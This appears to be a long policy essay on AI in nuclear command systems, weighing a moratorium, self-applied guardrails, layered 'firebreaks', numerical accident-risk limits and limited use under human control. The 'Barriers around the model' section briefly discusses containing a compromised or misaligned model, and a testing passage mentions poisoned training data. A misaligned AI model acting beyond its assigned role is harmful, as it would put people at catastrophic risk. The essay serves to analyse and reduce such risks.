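Saltini's rating of sensor-data analysis as moderate causes more problems for her argument. The system in her 2029 scenario analyses sensor data, and a missile already in flight is not a launch preparation, so on the plainest reading the detector has moderate impact. It is also a specialised deep-learning model, and nothing in the scenario suggests it is a foundation model. For both reasons, the November pause may not cover it. The earlier version, which covers all neural networks in critical systems, would have barred the United States from installing it.

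The report doesn't say that "sensor data analysis" covers only routine processing, such as removing noise from a radar signal, or that a system that announces an attack belongs higher up, though that would be a sensible reading. A moderate rating is also hard to reconcile with Saltini's own warnings about natural phenomena being mistaken for missiles. States could fix the category by rating each sensor tool according to the decision that depends on its output. A program that cleans radar data for later study would remain moderate, while one whose alarm goes to the president would be high or very high.

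The autonomy scale would not catch the detector either, for the same reason the human-in-the-loop rule would not. A person made the decision in 2029, so the system counts as semi-autonomous at most, however little information that person had.

Some systems fall outside the profile because they are not part of NC3. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up decision cycles and shapes what commanders believe. He distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. Advanced AI can affect both. Saltini rates only positions in the hardware and software, so the profile gives no rating to a chatbot that influences a nuclear planner indirectly,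 through an intelligence summary.

### Guardrails that a state applies to itself

The ELN's next major proposal, Bianco and Paul's 2024 framework, consists of voluntary measures that each state can apply alone and does not call for a joint pause. Its checklist, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, pairs every guardrail with open-ended questions for officials to answer about their own systems. The guardrails include assessments, training programmes, good practices and public pledges.

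One pledge would preserve much of the moratorium. States would publicly commit not to put AI-powered systems into NC3, especially in combination with growing automation, unless the systems are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". This condition resembles Saltini's for ending the moratorium, but omits the words "entirely" and "solved". The pledge covers image detectors as well as language models. But each state would judge for itself when a system had met the standard, so a government could declare a new LLM trustworthy soon after making the pledge.

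The framework's practical guardrails are more demanding. States should use AI in NC3 only for applications in which they have tested it thoroughly. They should define each permitted use explicitly and keep the system within it for its entire life. This restriction would be useful for LLMs, since an officer can ask a model approved for drafting routine reports for advice just by typing a different question. States should also have backup systems that run in parallel, fallback procedures for manual intervention, and separate channels for critical alerts. In the 2029 scenario, a parallel warning system might have given the operator something other than the detector's record to rely on. The framework therefore covers the detector, which the November pause may leave out.

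Under several of the proposed measures, states would train operators to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and would test their skills through simulations and regular examinations. Assessors would look for signs that staff relied too much on AI. States would also not give machines authority to launch nuclear weapons, and would require human oversight when systems identify targets for those weapons.

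Bianco and Paul also recommend fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines whether its weapons, warning systems and command network would remain safe after a malfunction or cyber attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, also calls for a new generation of these reviews in every country with nuclear weapons and says that AI integration is already underway.

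A government can adopt voluntary measures without trusting its rivals or revealing its systems, which avoids the main obstacle to a moratorium. But like the risk profile, these measures set no standard that a state could fail. A state is asked how "robust and resilient" its backups are and what metrics it uses in testing, and any answer is acceptable. A military could learn a great deal by answering such questions honestly, but it could also complete the checklist carelessly and change nothing. In a 2025 brief, Saltini tried to supply a firmer standard by asking for risk thresholds.

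### Barriers around the model

The ELN's Firebreaks project responds to dissatisfaction with general advice. Its project page describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot", partly because military AI is new and nuclear operations are secret. The page also calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient to prevent every kind of accident. A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading, and the name suggests measures that would keep an AI failure from becoming a nuclear one. The project draws on the 2024 framework, including its calls for fail-safe reviews and human control.

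The ELN's partners are the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds the work. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations are to draw up a menu of specific policies. The partners will then use tabletop exercises, among other methods, to judge whether the policies are adequate for the United States. In a second phase, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The ELN will contribute mainly to this phase, through its European network. Starting with the United States makes sense because the proposal must fit real procedures and the American system is the best documented, but the first version may depend on American arrangements. For example, a barrier designed around two independent warning sensors would need rethinking for a state that has only one.

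No results from the project appear to be public as of early December 2026. The September event at which Shanahan spoke had almost the same title as the project. The November issue of the Arms Control Association's journal carried his remarks and an article on making human control operational, but did not present either as a finding of Firebreaks. The association's editorial position gives some indication of what might follow. Its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also calls for independent audits and for regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Reporting and audits would go well beyond the 2024 checklist, because people outside the operating state's own staff would see at least some of the answers.

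Gryazin uses the same image in his July 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, calling the barriers he wants around AI tools "layered firebreaks". For example, an LLM that summarises warning reports might be able to read but not alter them, and have no connection to the systems that transmit orders. If one barrier failed, another would still separate the model from the weapons. Engineers could build such barriers without understanding how the model works inside, so they wouldn't have to wait for full interpretability.

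Such barriers help most against tampering and misalignment, because they limit what a compromised or misbehaving model can reach. They do little against mistakes a model makes within its assigned role. An AI adviser allowed to suggest responses can suggest a disastrous one, and the 2029 detector sent its false alarm through the channel its designers had provided. For such cases, Gryazin wants leaders to know when an assessment comes from AI, to be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and to have the authority and time to disregard it.

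He favours hotlines and notifications to create that time, and he wants them to cover AI incidents and exercises involving autonomous systems. He also recommends de-alerting, which lengthens the time a state needs to launch its weapons and reduces the pressure to act on a warning. The officers of 2029 could have waited to see whether any missile arrived if their forces had been off alert and the plan had not depended on launching before impact. American leaders would accept that wait only if they believed enough of their forces would survive a real attack.

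## Numerical limits on accident risk in place of a ban

Saltini's moratorium and the barriers that other ELN writers later proposed restrict what a state may install and what the installed system may interact with. In December 2024, Saltini and Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* for a rule about results instead. They proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and then configure their command systems, with or without AI, to stay below it.

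The article appeared in *War on the Rocks*, an American online magazine, and is not an ELN publication. Saltini wrote it with Yanliang Pan, who works on AI and nuclear energy at the James Martin Center. They also count a strike as accidental if leaders order it because they believe a false warning.

Three weeks earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan think this promise does little to reduce the danger, since a person can approve a launch based on false data, and that nobody has a simple way to verify it. They make the same complaint about "the exclusion of certain types of frontier AI systems". They write that such a rule, though it may look categorical, is tied to one technology and does not guarantee that the risk falls below any particular level.

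The article does not discuss the moratorium that Saltini had proposed a year earlier, but its criticism applies to that proposal too. A pause on foundation models might not cover the 2029 detector, and it would not address older causes of false alarms, which have included weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time. A limit on the probability of an accident would cover both the detector and these older causes.

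### From required parts to a required result

Saltini and Pan take their model from the regulation of American nuclear power plants. Regulators at first prescribed the redundant safety features a reactor had to have, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. In their account, this began to change with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probabilities of accidents and radioactive releases. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, investigators recommended wider use of the study's methods, and in 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted that approach in a policy statement.

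The methods are called probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires several safeguards to fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier ones have failed. If any one of several rare failures would cause the accident, the analyst adds their probabilities.

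Regulators also moved towards performance-based rules, which specify the required outcome but not how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device. By 1986 it had set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large radioactive release per 1,000,000 years of operation. This flexibility became more valuable as engineers proposed new kinds of reactor that did not need many of the safety features prescribed for the old ones.

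Saltini and Pan expect the same advantage with AI. New models will fail in ways that no list of safeguards covers, and states will put AI in different places for their own reasons. Engineers cannot trace every fault inside an opaque model, but they may be able to estimate how often the model fails and how often other parts of the system catch the failure.

The paper gives no derivation for its figure of 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The figure is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, yet a nuclear war could kill far more people than a reactor accident. The limit would also apply to each nuclear-armed state separately. If all nine only just met it, the combined risk would be about 9 in 10,000,000 per year, nearly the level that the American regulator accepted for a large release from a single reactor.

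Someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the idea of a risk threshold to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies and safety organisations are now setting the limits themselves and using a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker ones for military AI. A limit negotiated by nuclear powers would at least come from governments, but most of the people exposed to the risk live in other countries. Saltini and Pan propose involving those countries through the NPT review process after the United States and China have reached a preliminary agreement.

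### One false report in ten years

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when a model hallucinates threat data. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or human operators may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for a recommended strike. They give no probabilities for these steps, so the figures below are invented. Each cell shows the chance of the step, then how often per year events get that far.

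| Step | Independent safeguards | Safeguards that rely on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a false threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Redundant sensors fail to correct it | 1 in 100 (1 in 1,000 per year) | 1 in 2 (1 in 20 per year) |
| Human checks also fail | 1 in 10 (1 in 10,000 per year) | 1 in 2 (1 in 40 per year) |
| A launch order follows | 1 in 100 (1 in 1,000,000 per year) | 1 in 100 (1 in 4,000 per year) |

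If the safeguards are independent, the risk is ten times the example limit, even though the sensors catch 99% of false reports and people catch 90% of the rest. The state could comply by making any one step ten times less likely, for instance by adding another sensor or taking the model out of the warning chain. But this one kind of error would then use up the whole limit, which applies to the total risk from all initiating events, including cyber attacks and faults in equipment that contains no AI.

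In the right-hand column, the sensor software and the displays people use for checking both depend on the model that made the mistake. Each safeguard now fails half the time, and the risk is 2,500 times the limit. The best argument for doing the calculation is that a rule requiring two safeguards and a human in the loop would approve both systems, although one is 250 times as dangerous as the other.

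### A threshold of "never", and a framework without a number

Two months after the article, Saltini set a different threshold in the policy brief that the ELN republished: "a failure of AI should never result in catastrophic consequences". Read literally, this limits the risk to zero, which no system that can influence a launch could meet. It makes more sense as a design rule that no AI failure should be enough on its own to cause a catastrophe.

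The design rule and the numerical limit can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The system with independent safeguards satisfies the rule because sensors and people stand between the model and a launch, but it exceeds the limit. A single model with no backup would break the rule but could in principle meet the limit if it almost never failed. A cautious state might apply both, since the rule does not depend on estimating a tiny probability.

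The brief proposes to quantify risk from three variables: the model's technological attributes, the scope of its role within or next to NC3, and the level of human control and redundancy. Neither the brief nor the 2023 risk profile explains how to combine them. One way is to use an event tree, in which the model's attributes largely determine how often it makes a false report, its role determines what the report can set in motion, and control and redundancy determine how often someone or something stops it.

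Numerical limits are harder to apply to systems next to NC3, as Saltini acknowledges. A faulty intelligence summary might never trigger an alarm, but it could persuade leaders that an attack was coming and make them more likely to order a launch when an unrelated alarm sounded. An analyst who looked only at the warning system would miss this. Saltini wants the European Union to commission research into such pathways, which could inform thresholds that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states might agree on. In a loose civilian precedent, 27 states and the EU agreed at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on defining risk thresholds for AI, though China did not sign.

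The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes work that the United States could begin alone. Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the defence research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write a standard framework covering NC3 and warhead upkeep. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for the arsenal. According to the memo, none of the council's current members are AI specialists.

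Three kinds of test would form the core of the framework:

- Evaluators would measure how often a model produces false output under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data close to what it would meet in service, some of it probably secret.
- They would put the model in front of operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, and observe how far those operators deferred to it.
- They would simulate attacks such as poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, and study how both the model and its operators reacted.

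These tests could supply some of the numbers needed for an event tree, especially the rate of false reports and the chance that people fail to catch one. But the memo sets no limit on accident risk, so officials would still have to decide how much to accept.

Something of this kind is needed. Participants in a February 2025 workshop, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The organisers recommended comparing each proposal with alternatives that need no AI, such as changes of doctrine or simpler upgrades. A year later, following a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) found that testing still lagged behind use. It called for a testing regime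 specific to nuclear-related AI, which would measure how people and models perform together as well as the model's reliability.

### Too few accidents to count

Showing from experience that the risk of an accidental launch is no higher than 1 in 10,000,000 per year, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would take about 30 million years without one. Seventy years without one are compatible with a risk as high as about 4% per year. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, concludes that direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war is scarce and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on.

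The cryptographer Martin Hellman answers in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that near misses can also be used to estimate risk. His example is the Concorde crash of 2000, in which a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde had never had a fatal accident before, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have estimated the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman uses the near misses of the nuclear age in a similar way and puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1% per year. At that rate, a child born today would more likely than not experience one in an 85-year lifetime. He argues that such an estimate is useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

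AI in nuclear systems has no comparable public record of near misses. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt the reactor and aerospace methods to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, partly because they think current assessments rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. One obstacle, according to *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, is that AI systems can develop behaviour with no historical precedent, so past patterns are a poor guide to it.

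*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied this method before today's AI, using a fault tree for an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. The study had real data for the lowest level. Between 1977 and 1983, American operators held from 43 to 255 conferences a year about a possible attack, and nearly all of the alarms went no further. In three of those seven years, two alarms a year led to a more serious conference.

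Higher up the tree, they had to estimate the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm, which has never happened. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the historical record. After n alarms without a launch, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2), or one in five after three alarms. When there have been few serious alarms, the estimate still depends heavily on the starting assumption.

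Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.009 per year, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.07. On the more optimistic assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median was 0.003 and the range was 0.00001 to 0.05. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways a launch could happen.

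Even so, the lowest of these figures is 100 times the limit that Saltini and Pan offer as an example, and the main median is 90,000 times that limit. If the estimates are even roughly right, the United States and Russia were far over the limit before either installed a modern neural network. The limit is also in tension with the broader goal it is meant to serve, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. An AI tool that halved the risk would meet that goal, but the system containing it would still far exceed the limit.

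Comparisons between options are more reliable than estimates of total risk, because an error that affects both options may largely cancel out. In the same model, the median fell from 0.009 to 0.003 if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to resolve an alarm. It fell to 0.005 if both lowered their alert level half the time. The Federation's workshop wanted officials to consider non-AI alternatives like these. The National Academies doubt that an overall figure for the risk of nuclear war is much use to policy, but they see value in comparing options and in narrower questions, such as how reliably a given detector works.

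### Failures that arrive together

A crisis, like a shared model, could make safeguards fail together. Sensors may misread unusual military activity, operators have less time to check, and leaders are readier to believe the worst, so the risk rises on every branch of the tree at once. Barrett and colleagues' risk model attributes about half the average risk to crises, although it assumes a most likely rate of one crisis every 50 years, each lasting between 13 and 30 days. An analyst who used peacetime averages at each step would badly underestimate the total risk.

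The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the same study, prescribes conditional probabilities for this problem. The analyst asks how often human checks fail given a crisis, a false report and a failed sensor, rather than how often they fail in general. This is correct, but it makes the shortage of data worse because hardly anyone has observed that combination. Deliberate attack is even harder to model, because an enemy who has tampered with an AI model can choose the moment when the other safeguards are weakest, whereas a component that wears out fails at random.

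Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak on human behaviour, organisations and safety culture. Reactor regulators have therefore kept some prescriptive rules and still require layers of redundant safety systems. Saltini and Pan want the same for nuclear command, with risk estimates used to show where the layers are needed. Hellman adds that a reactor's cooling pump usually either works or doesn't, while a crisis can be more or less dangerous. Tests with tired operators would help with the human part of the tree by measuring how often people catch a machine's errors, provided that people behave in an exercise as they would with real missiles apparently on the way.

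Secrecy limits who can estimate the risk. Outsiders do not know how the components of a warning system fail or depend on one another, and a state that published figures on this would show its enemies where to strike. Its own analysts could use the figures, but governments have little practice at making such estimates. The National Academies found that American agencies assess the risk of nuclear war mostly through intelligence judgements, exercises and war games. In an earlier paper on inadvertent nuclear war, RAND could not identify any method that the United States used consistently.

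Analysts working in secret could also get the answer their superiors wanted. If each of the four figures in the independent column might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could lie anywhere between about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 81,000,000 per year, so an analyst could pass or fail the same system without using an implausible number. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel strategically weak to accept more risk in return for speed. Other governments would have to take the result on trust unless they found a way to verify it.

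### If the calculation fails

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that countries may find they cannot confidently quantify the risk, or that even the lowest achievable figure is unacceptable for humanity. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

That is a fair reply to a government that thinks such a promise is enough. Officials who tried to fill in the tree would have to find out which safeguards share a model, a sensor or a data source, and they could fix any problems they found without knowing the final probability. The reply is less useful to an official who must decide whether to install a system whose risk nobody can calculate. A company that cannot show its reactor is safe does not get a licence, but no authority licenses nuclear command systems, and Saltini and Pan do not say what a state should do in the meantime.

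How far the proposal differs from a ban depends on how states would treat systems whose risk they could not estimate. If states excluded them, an LLM that advises on retaliation would stay out for as long as testers had no correct answers to score it against. The limit would then work as a moratorium, and a broader one than Saltini requested in November 2023, because it would also cover specialised detectors that nobody had managed to assess. If states instead admitted such systems until someone proved them dangerous, the limit would restrain only the tools that analysts already understood.

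## The case for limited use under human control

People who favour limited use would let AI do some tasks in or near NC3 but leave the decision to launch with a person. They point out that nuclear systems are not safe without AI either, since states already have false alarms, overlooked evidence and ageing computers. Saltini and other ELN writers accept many of the same tasks. The two sides disagree mostly about early warning and advice to leaders, where AI could help most and also do the most harm.

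### What AI might do better

In 1962, the CIA had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula, where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads and civilian ships rarely docked. It also had photographs of the ship unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the crisis. By then, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that the CIA's files contained strong evidence of warheads there. O'Brien (2019) uses the case in *Whither Skynet?* to argue that software for sorting and linking intelligence could make a crisis much safer.

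It is a good example because the CIA already had the data, and the software would not have needed to judge Soviet intentions. But hindsight makes the task look easier than it was. A program that flagged every ship at an unusual port would have flagged many harmless ones, and analysts would have had to check them all.

The volume of data has grown enormously since then. By 2014, O'Brien notes, the US Navy was using as little as 5% of what its sensors collected. In October 2024, General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave similar reasons for using AI. He expected it to automate data collection and processing and speed up sharing with allies.

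AI could also help by combining the infrared and radar data that warning centres already compare with other sources, such as satellite photographs. An alarm is less credible if the photographs show no preparations at the launch site. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Verification is the most valuable of these, because a tool that exposed a false alarm early would make a mistaken launch less likely.

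Software also doesn't get tired. A warning crew may watch its screens for years without seeing an attack, and a program applies the same check at the end of a night shift as at the start. But a faulty program makes the same mistake on every shift in every centre that uses it, whereas a tired officer's lapse usually affects one place on one night.

The last argument is that the United States has to replace much of its NC3 anyway. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, promised to sustain and modernise it. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that in August 2026 he called the renewal of the nuclear forces a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop saw an opportunity here, because much of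 the system is too old to run modern AI, which gives planners time to decide where to allow it. But the need to replace old computers doesn't justify putting neural networks in the new ones, since modern hardware running fixed rules would also solve the problem.

### More time for leaders

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) makes a short, fairly hopeful argument for AI in early warning. Messmer reasons that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which might give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that AI would instead speed up decisions and leave leaders less time.

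Messmer acknowledges the risk of false positives. She recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of 1983, doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight and clouds for launches. The story also suggests a use for AI, since a model that took account of cloud cover and the angle of the sun might have rejected the signal before it reached Petrov. It would have been much harder to build a model that shared his doubt about the number of missiles, which came from his idea of how a real attack would look.

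Like Saltini, she warns that developers have little data from real nuclear crises, and this shortage limits her own proposal. Sensors collect plenty of data on ordinary days, so a model could learn what normal activity looks like and help officers dismiss a false alarm in peacetime. In a crisis, that baseline would no longer be reliable. Her argument is therefore most convincing for the months before a crisis, when a mistake is also easiest to correct.

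The Federation's two meetings suggest criteria for choosing among uses of AI. Participants in 2025 thought AI most beneficial where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the work. Predictive maintenance meets all four conditions. If a model wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, a technician inspects a healthy pump. Advice on retaliation fails the first three and meets the fourth only partly, in that a person makes the final choice.

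Early warning is harder to classify. The 2025 participants considered it a low-stakes use when discussing the rule-based software that already combines data streams, but they saw more risk in using generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable noted that using AI to combine early-warning data might make an accidental error more likely. It recommended starting with maintenance, limited monitoring, support for treaty verification, and finding software vulnerabilities. It also warned against function creep, in which a tool approved for one of these jobs is gradually used for more sensitive ones.

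This is the strongest version of the case for limited use. A state could gain experience where errors have minor consequences, and no one would have to trust an opaque model in an emergency. It offers much less support for the step Messmer hopes for, because success in maintenance would not show how a model behaves during a missile warning.

### What states are known to use

Public statements about AI in nuclear systems often mix current use with plans and guesses. In a measured account of the American position in June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*) judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence, planning, operations and office work. The table combines their account with statements by Cotton and the Federation's 2025 participants.

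| Status | Use of AI in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| In use within NC3 | Rule-based software that combines early-warning data | Federation of American Scientists |
| Under way within NC3 | AI for cybersecurity | Scharre and Depp |
| In use outside NC3 | Intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran | Scharre and Depp |
| Official aim | Automated processing and faster sharing of data in NC3 | General Cotton |
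| Thought likely | Exploration of machine learning and deep learning for nuclear forces | Federation of American Scientists |
| Unclear | Any plan to use generative AI in nuclear forces | Federation of American Scientists |

Only the first row describes a working part of the warning system, and the technology in that row has little in common with an LLM. Workshop participants thought LLMs might suit training, war games and intelligence work close to NC3, but said nobody understood the risks well.

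Statements by Strategic Command's leaders do not show whether American NC3 contains an LLM. Cotton called AI "central" to modernisation in 2025 but did not specify a type of model. When the Senate committee asked Correll about the main challenges of the job, he listed China, Russia, North Korea, ageing forces and the electromagnetic spectrum, but not AI. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he later discussed AI at an intelligence conference in Florida as one of several technologies changing the threats the United States faces.

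*IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology took their emerging findings on AI in NC3 to Strategic Command's 2026 symposium.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a more alarming picture. In September 2026 it wrote that AI was already supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. It named no nuclear program, and its examples were the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Its account and Scharre and Depp's could both be true if AI is spreading quickly through the forces and agencies around NC3 but slowly inside it. Far less is known about the other eight nuclear-armed states.

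### The "dead hand" proposal

A small minority wants to go much further. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force, argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that the United States might need an automated system for nuclear retaliation. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, would leave the president too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch.

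In their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. This would go beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, because the American system would assess the incoming threat itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership.

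Lowther and McGiffin were less certain than their title suggests. They considered three alternatives, including weapons better able to survive a first strike. They acknowledged that AI had failed many times and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. Their main concern was that the existing modernisation plan did not address the loss of time to respond to an attack. They returned to the idea in a March 2024 War on the Rocks article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

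In his reply, O'Brien first disputes the premise. He points out that hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, so they give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real but old danger. American missile submarines at sea could retaliate after a surprise attack, so the United States does not need a machine that launches within minutes.

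O'Brien also argues that a Go program always knows where the pieces are, whereas in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the satellites and networks that carry the remaining data. He would give leaders mobile command posts and more backup systems, and would use AI as a "decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". Most supporters of limited use take roughly the same position. His point about submarines is the most important, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack has little to gain from launching in a hurry.

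Schwartz and Horowitz raise a different possibility, that a state might automate its weapons to make threats. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In some versions, chosen at random, an automated system would carry out the threat. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Parliamentarians were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more credible.

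The experiment measured opinions about a written scenario, and leaders in a real crisis might react differently. It does suggest that an aggressor could find automation useful for reasons O'Brien's arguments do not address. Schwartz and Horowitz still advise NATO states not to automate launch, because a malfunction or a hack could start a nuclear war. They propose a multilateral ban.

### What the pledges promise

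Supporters of limited use rely on two pledges to keep AI from taking over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France told the NPT review conference that they would keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini quotes both in her 2025 brief.

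The 2022 pledge covers more than the American-Chinese statement. Under the pledge, a person must have some part in the work of an early-warning system, because the system informs a decision about nuclear weapons. The statement mentions only the decision itself. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, cite analysts who criticised the statement for omitting AI in the systems that a leader relies on before deciding.

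States have tried to extend the broader wording to more countries. A non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI repeated it almost exactly. Among nuclear-armed states, the three original signatories and Pakistan supported the document, but China did not. The United States included similar words in its own declaration on military AI but removed them in November 2023. American officials told Saltini or her sources in confidence that some countries opposed to nuclear weapons had feared the passage would legitimise those weapons.

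Messmer would like all nine nuclear-armed states to join the American-Chinese statement, or at least issue their own. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step. It gives governments an agreed reason to object if one of them announces an automatic launch system.

### Undefined terms and hidden systems

The first objection, raised in papers from the ELN and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is that nobody has defined human control. Su and colleagues at SIPRI observe that one state may take it to mean a human in the loop, who must approve an action, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop, who supervises the machine and can stop it. States have not specified which nuclear tasks need either kind of control.

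Supporters of the November 2024 statement already describe it in different ways. Messmer calls it an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, which would seem to prevent a president from asking an LLM for advice. Schwartz and Horowitz call it an informal agreement not to automate nuclear decision-making, which would allow the advice as long as the president made the choice. The statement does not specify when the human has to decide, so Lowther and McGiffin could even claim that their system complied because a president would have approved its responses beforehand.

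The second objection, which Saltini also raised with Pan, is that other states cannot see whether a government keeps its promise. Schwartz and Horowitz agree, because a state that shared its source code to prove compliance might reveal a weakness to its enemies. They add that a state might try to frighten others by pretending to have automated its weapons. They still favour a formal treaty, written into each country's own law, because states would then face more serious consequences for cheating.

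These objections show that the pledges are weak but not that they are useless. A government could define its terms for its own forces without a treaty. The Federation's 2025 workshop recommended turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keeping AI away from launch authority altogether. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements between states must likewise turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

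### The strike on Rawalpindi

Even a well-defined pledge might not cover errors that begin outside NC3, in the intelligence platforms and conventional weapons that Saltini warned about. Cotton shared part of this concern, and in 2024 he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Strategic Command depends on data from American defence intelligence agencies, so such errors could reach it.

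The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 allows a partial test. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research centre, say these missiles have AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the centres from which Pakistan commands its nuclear forces. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead.

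A conventional weapon with AI on board had therefore led to a nuclear decision, though nobody had put AI into either country's NC3 for that purpose. This could have happened even if both governments had kept a pledge of human control throughout. To that extent, it supports Saltini's argument.

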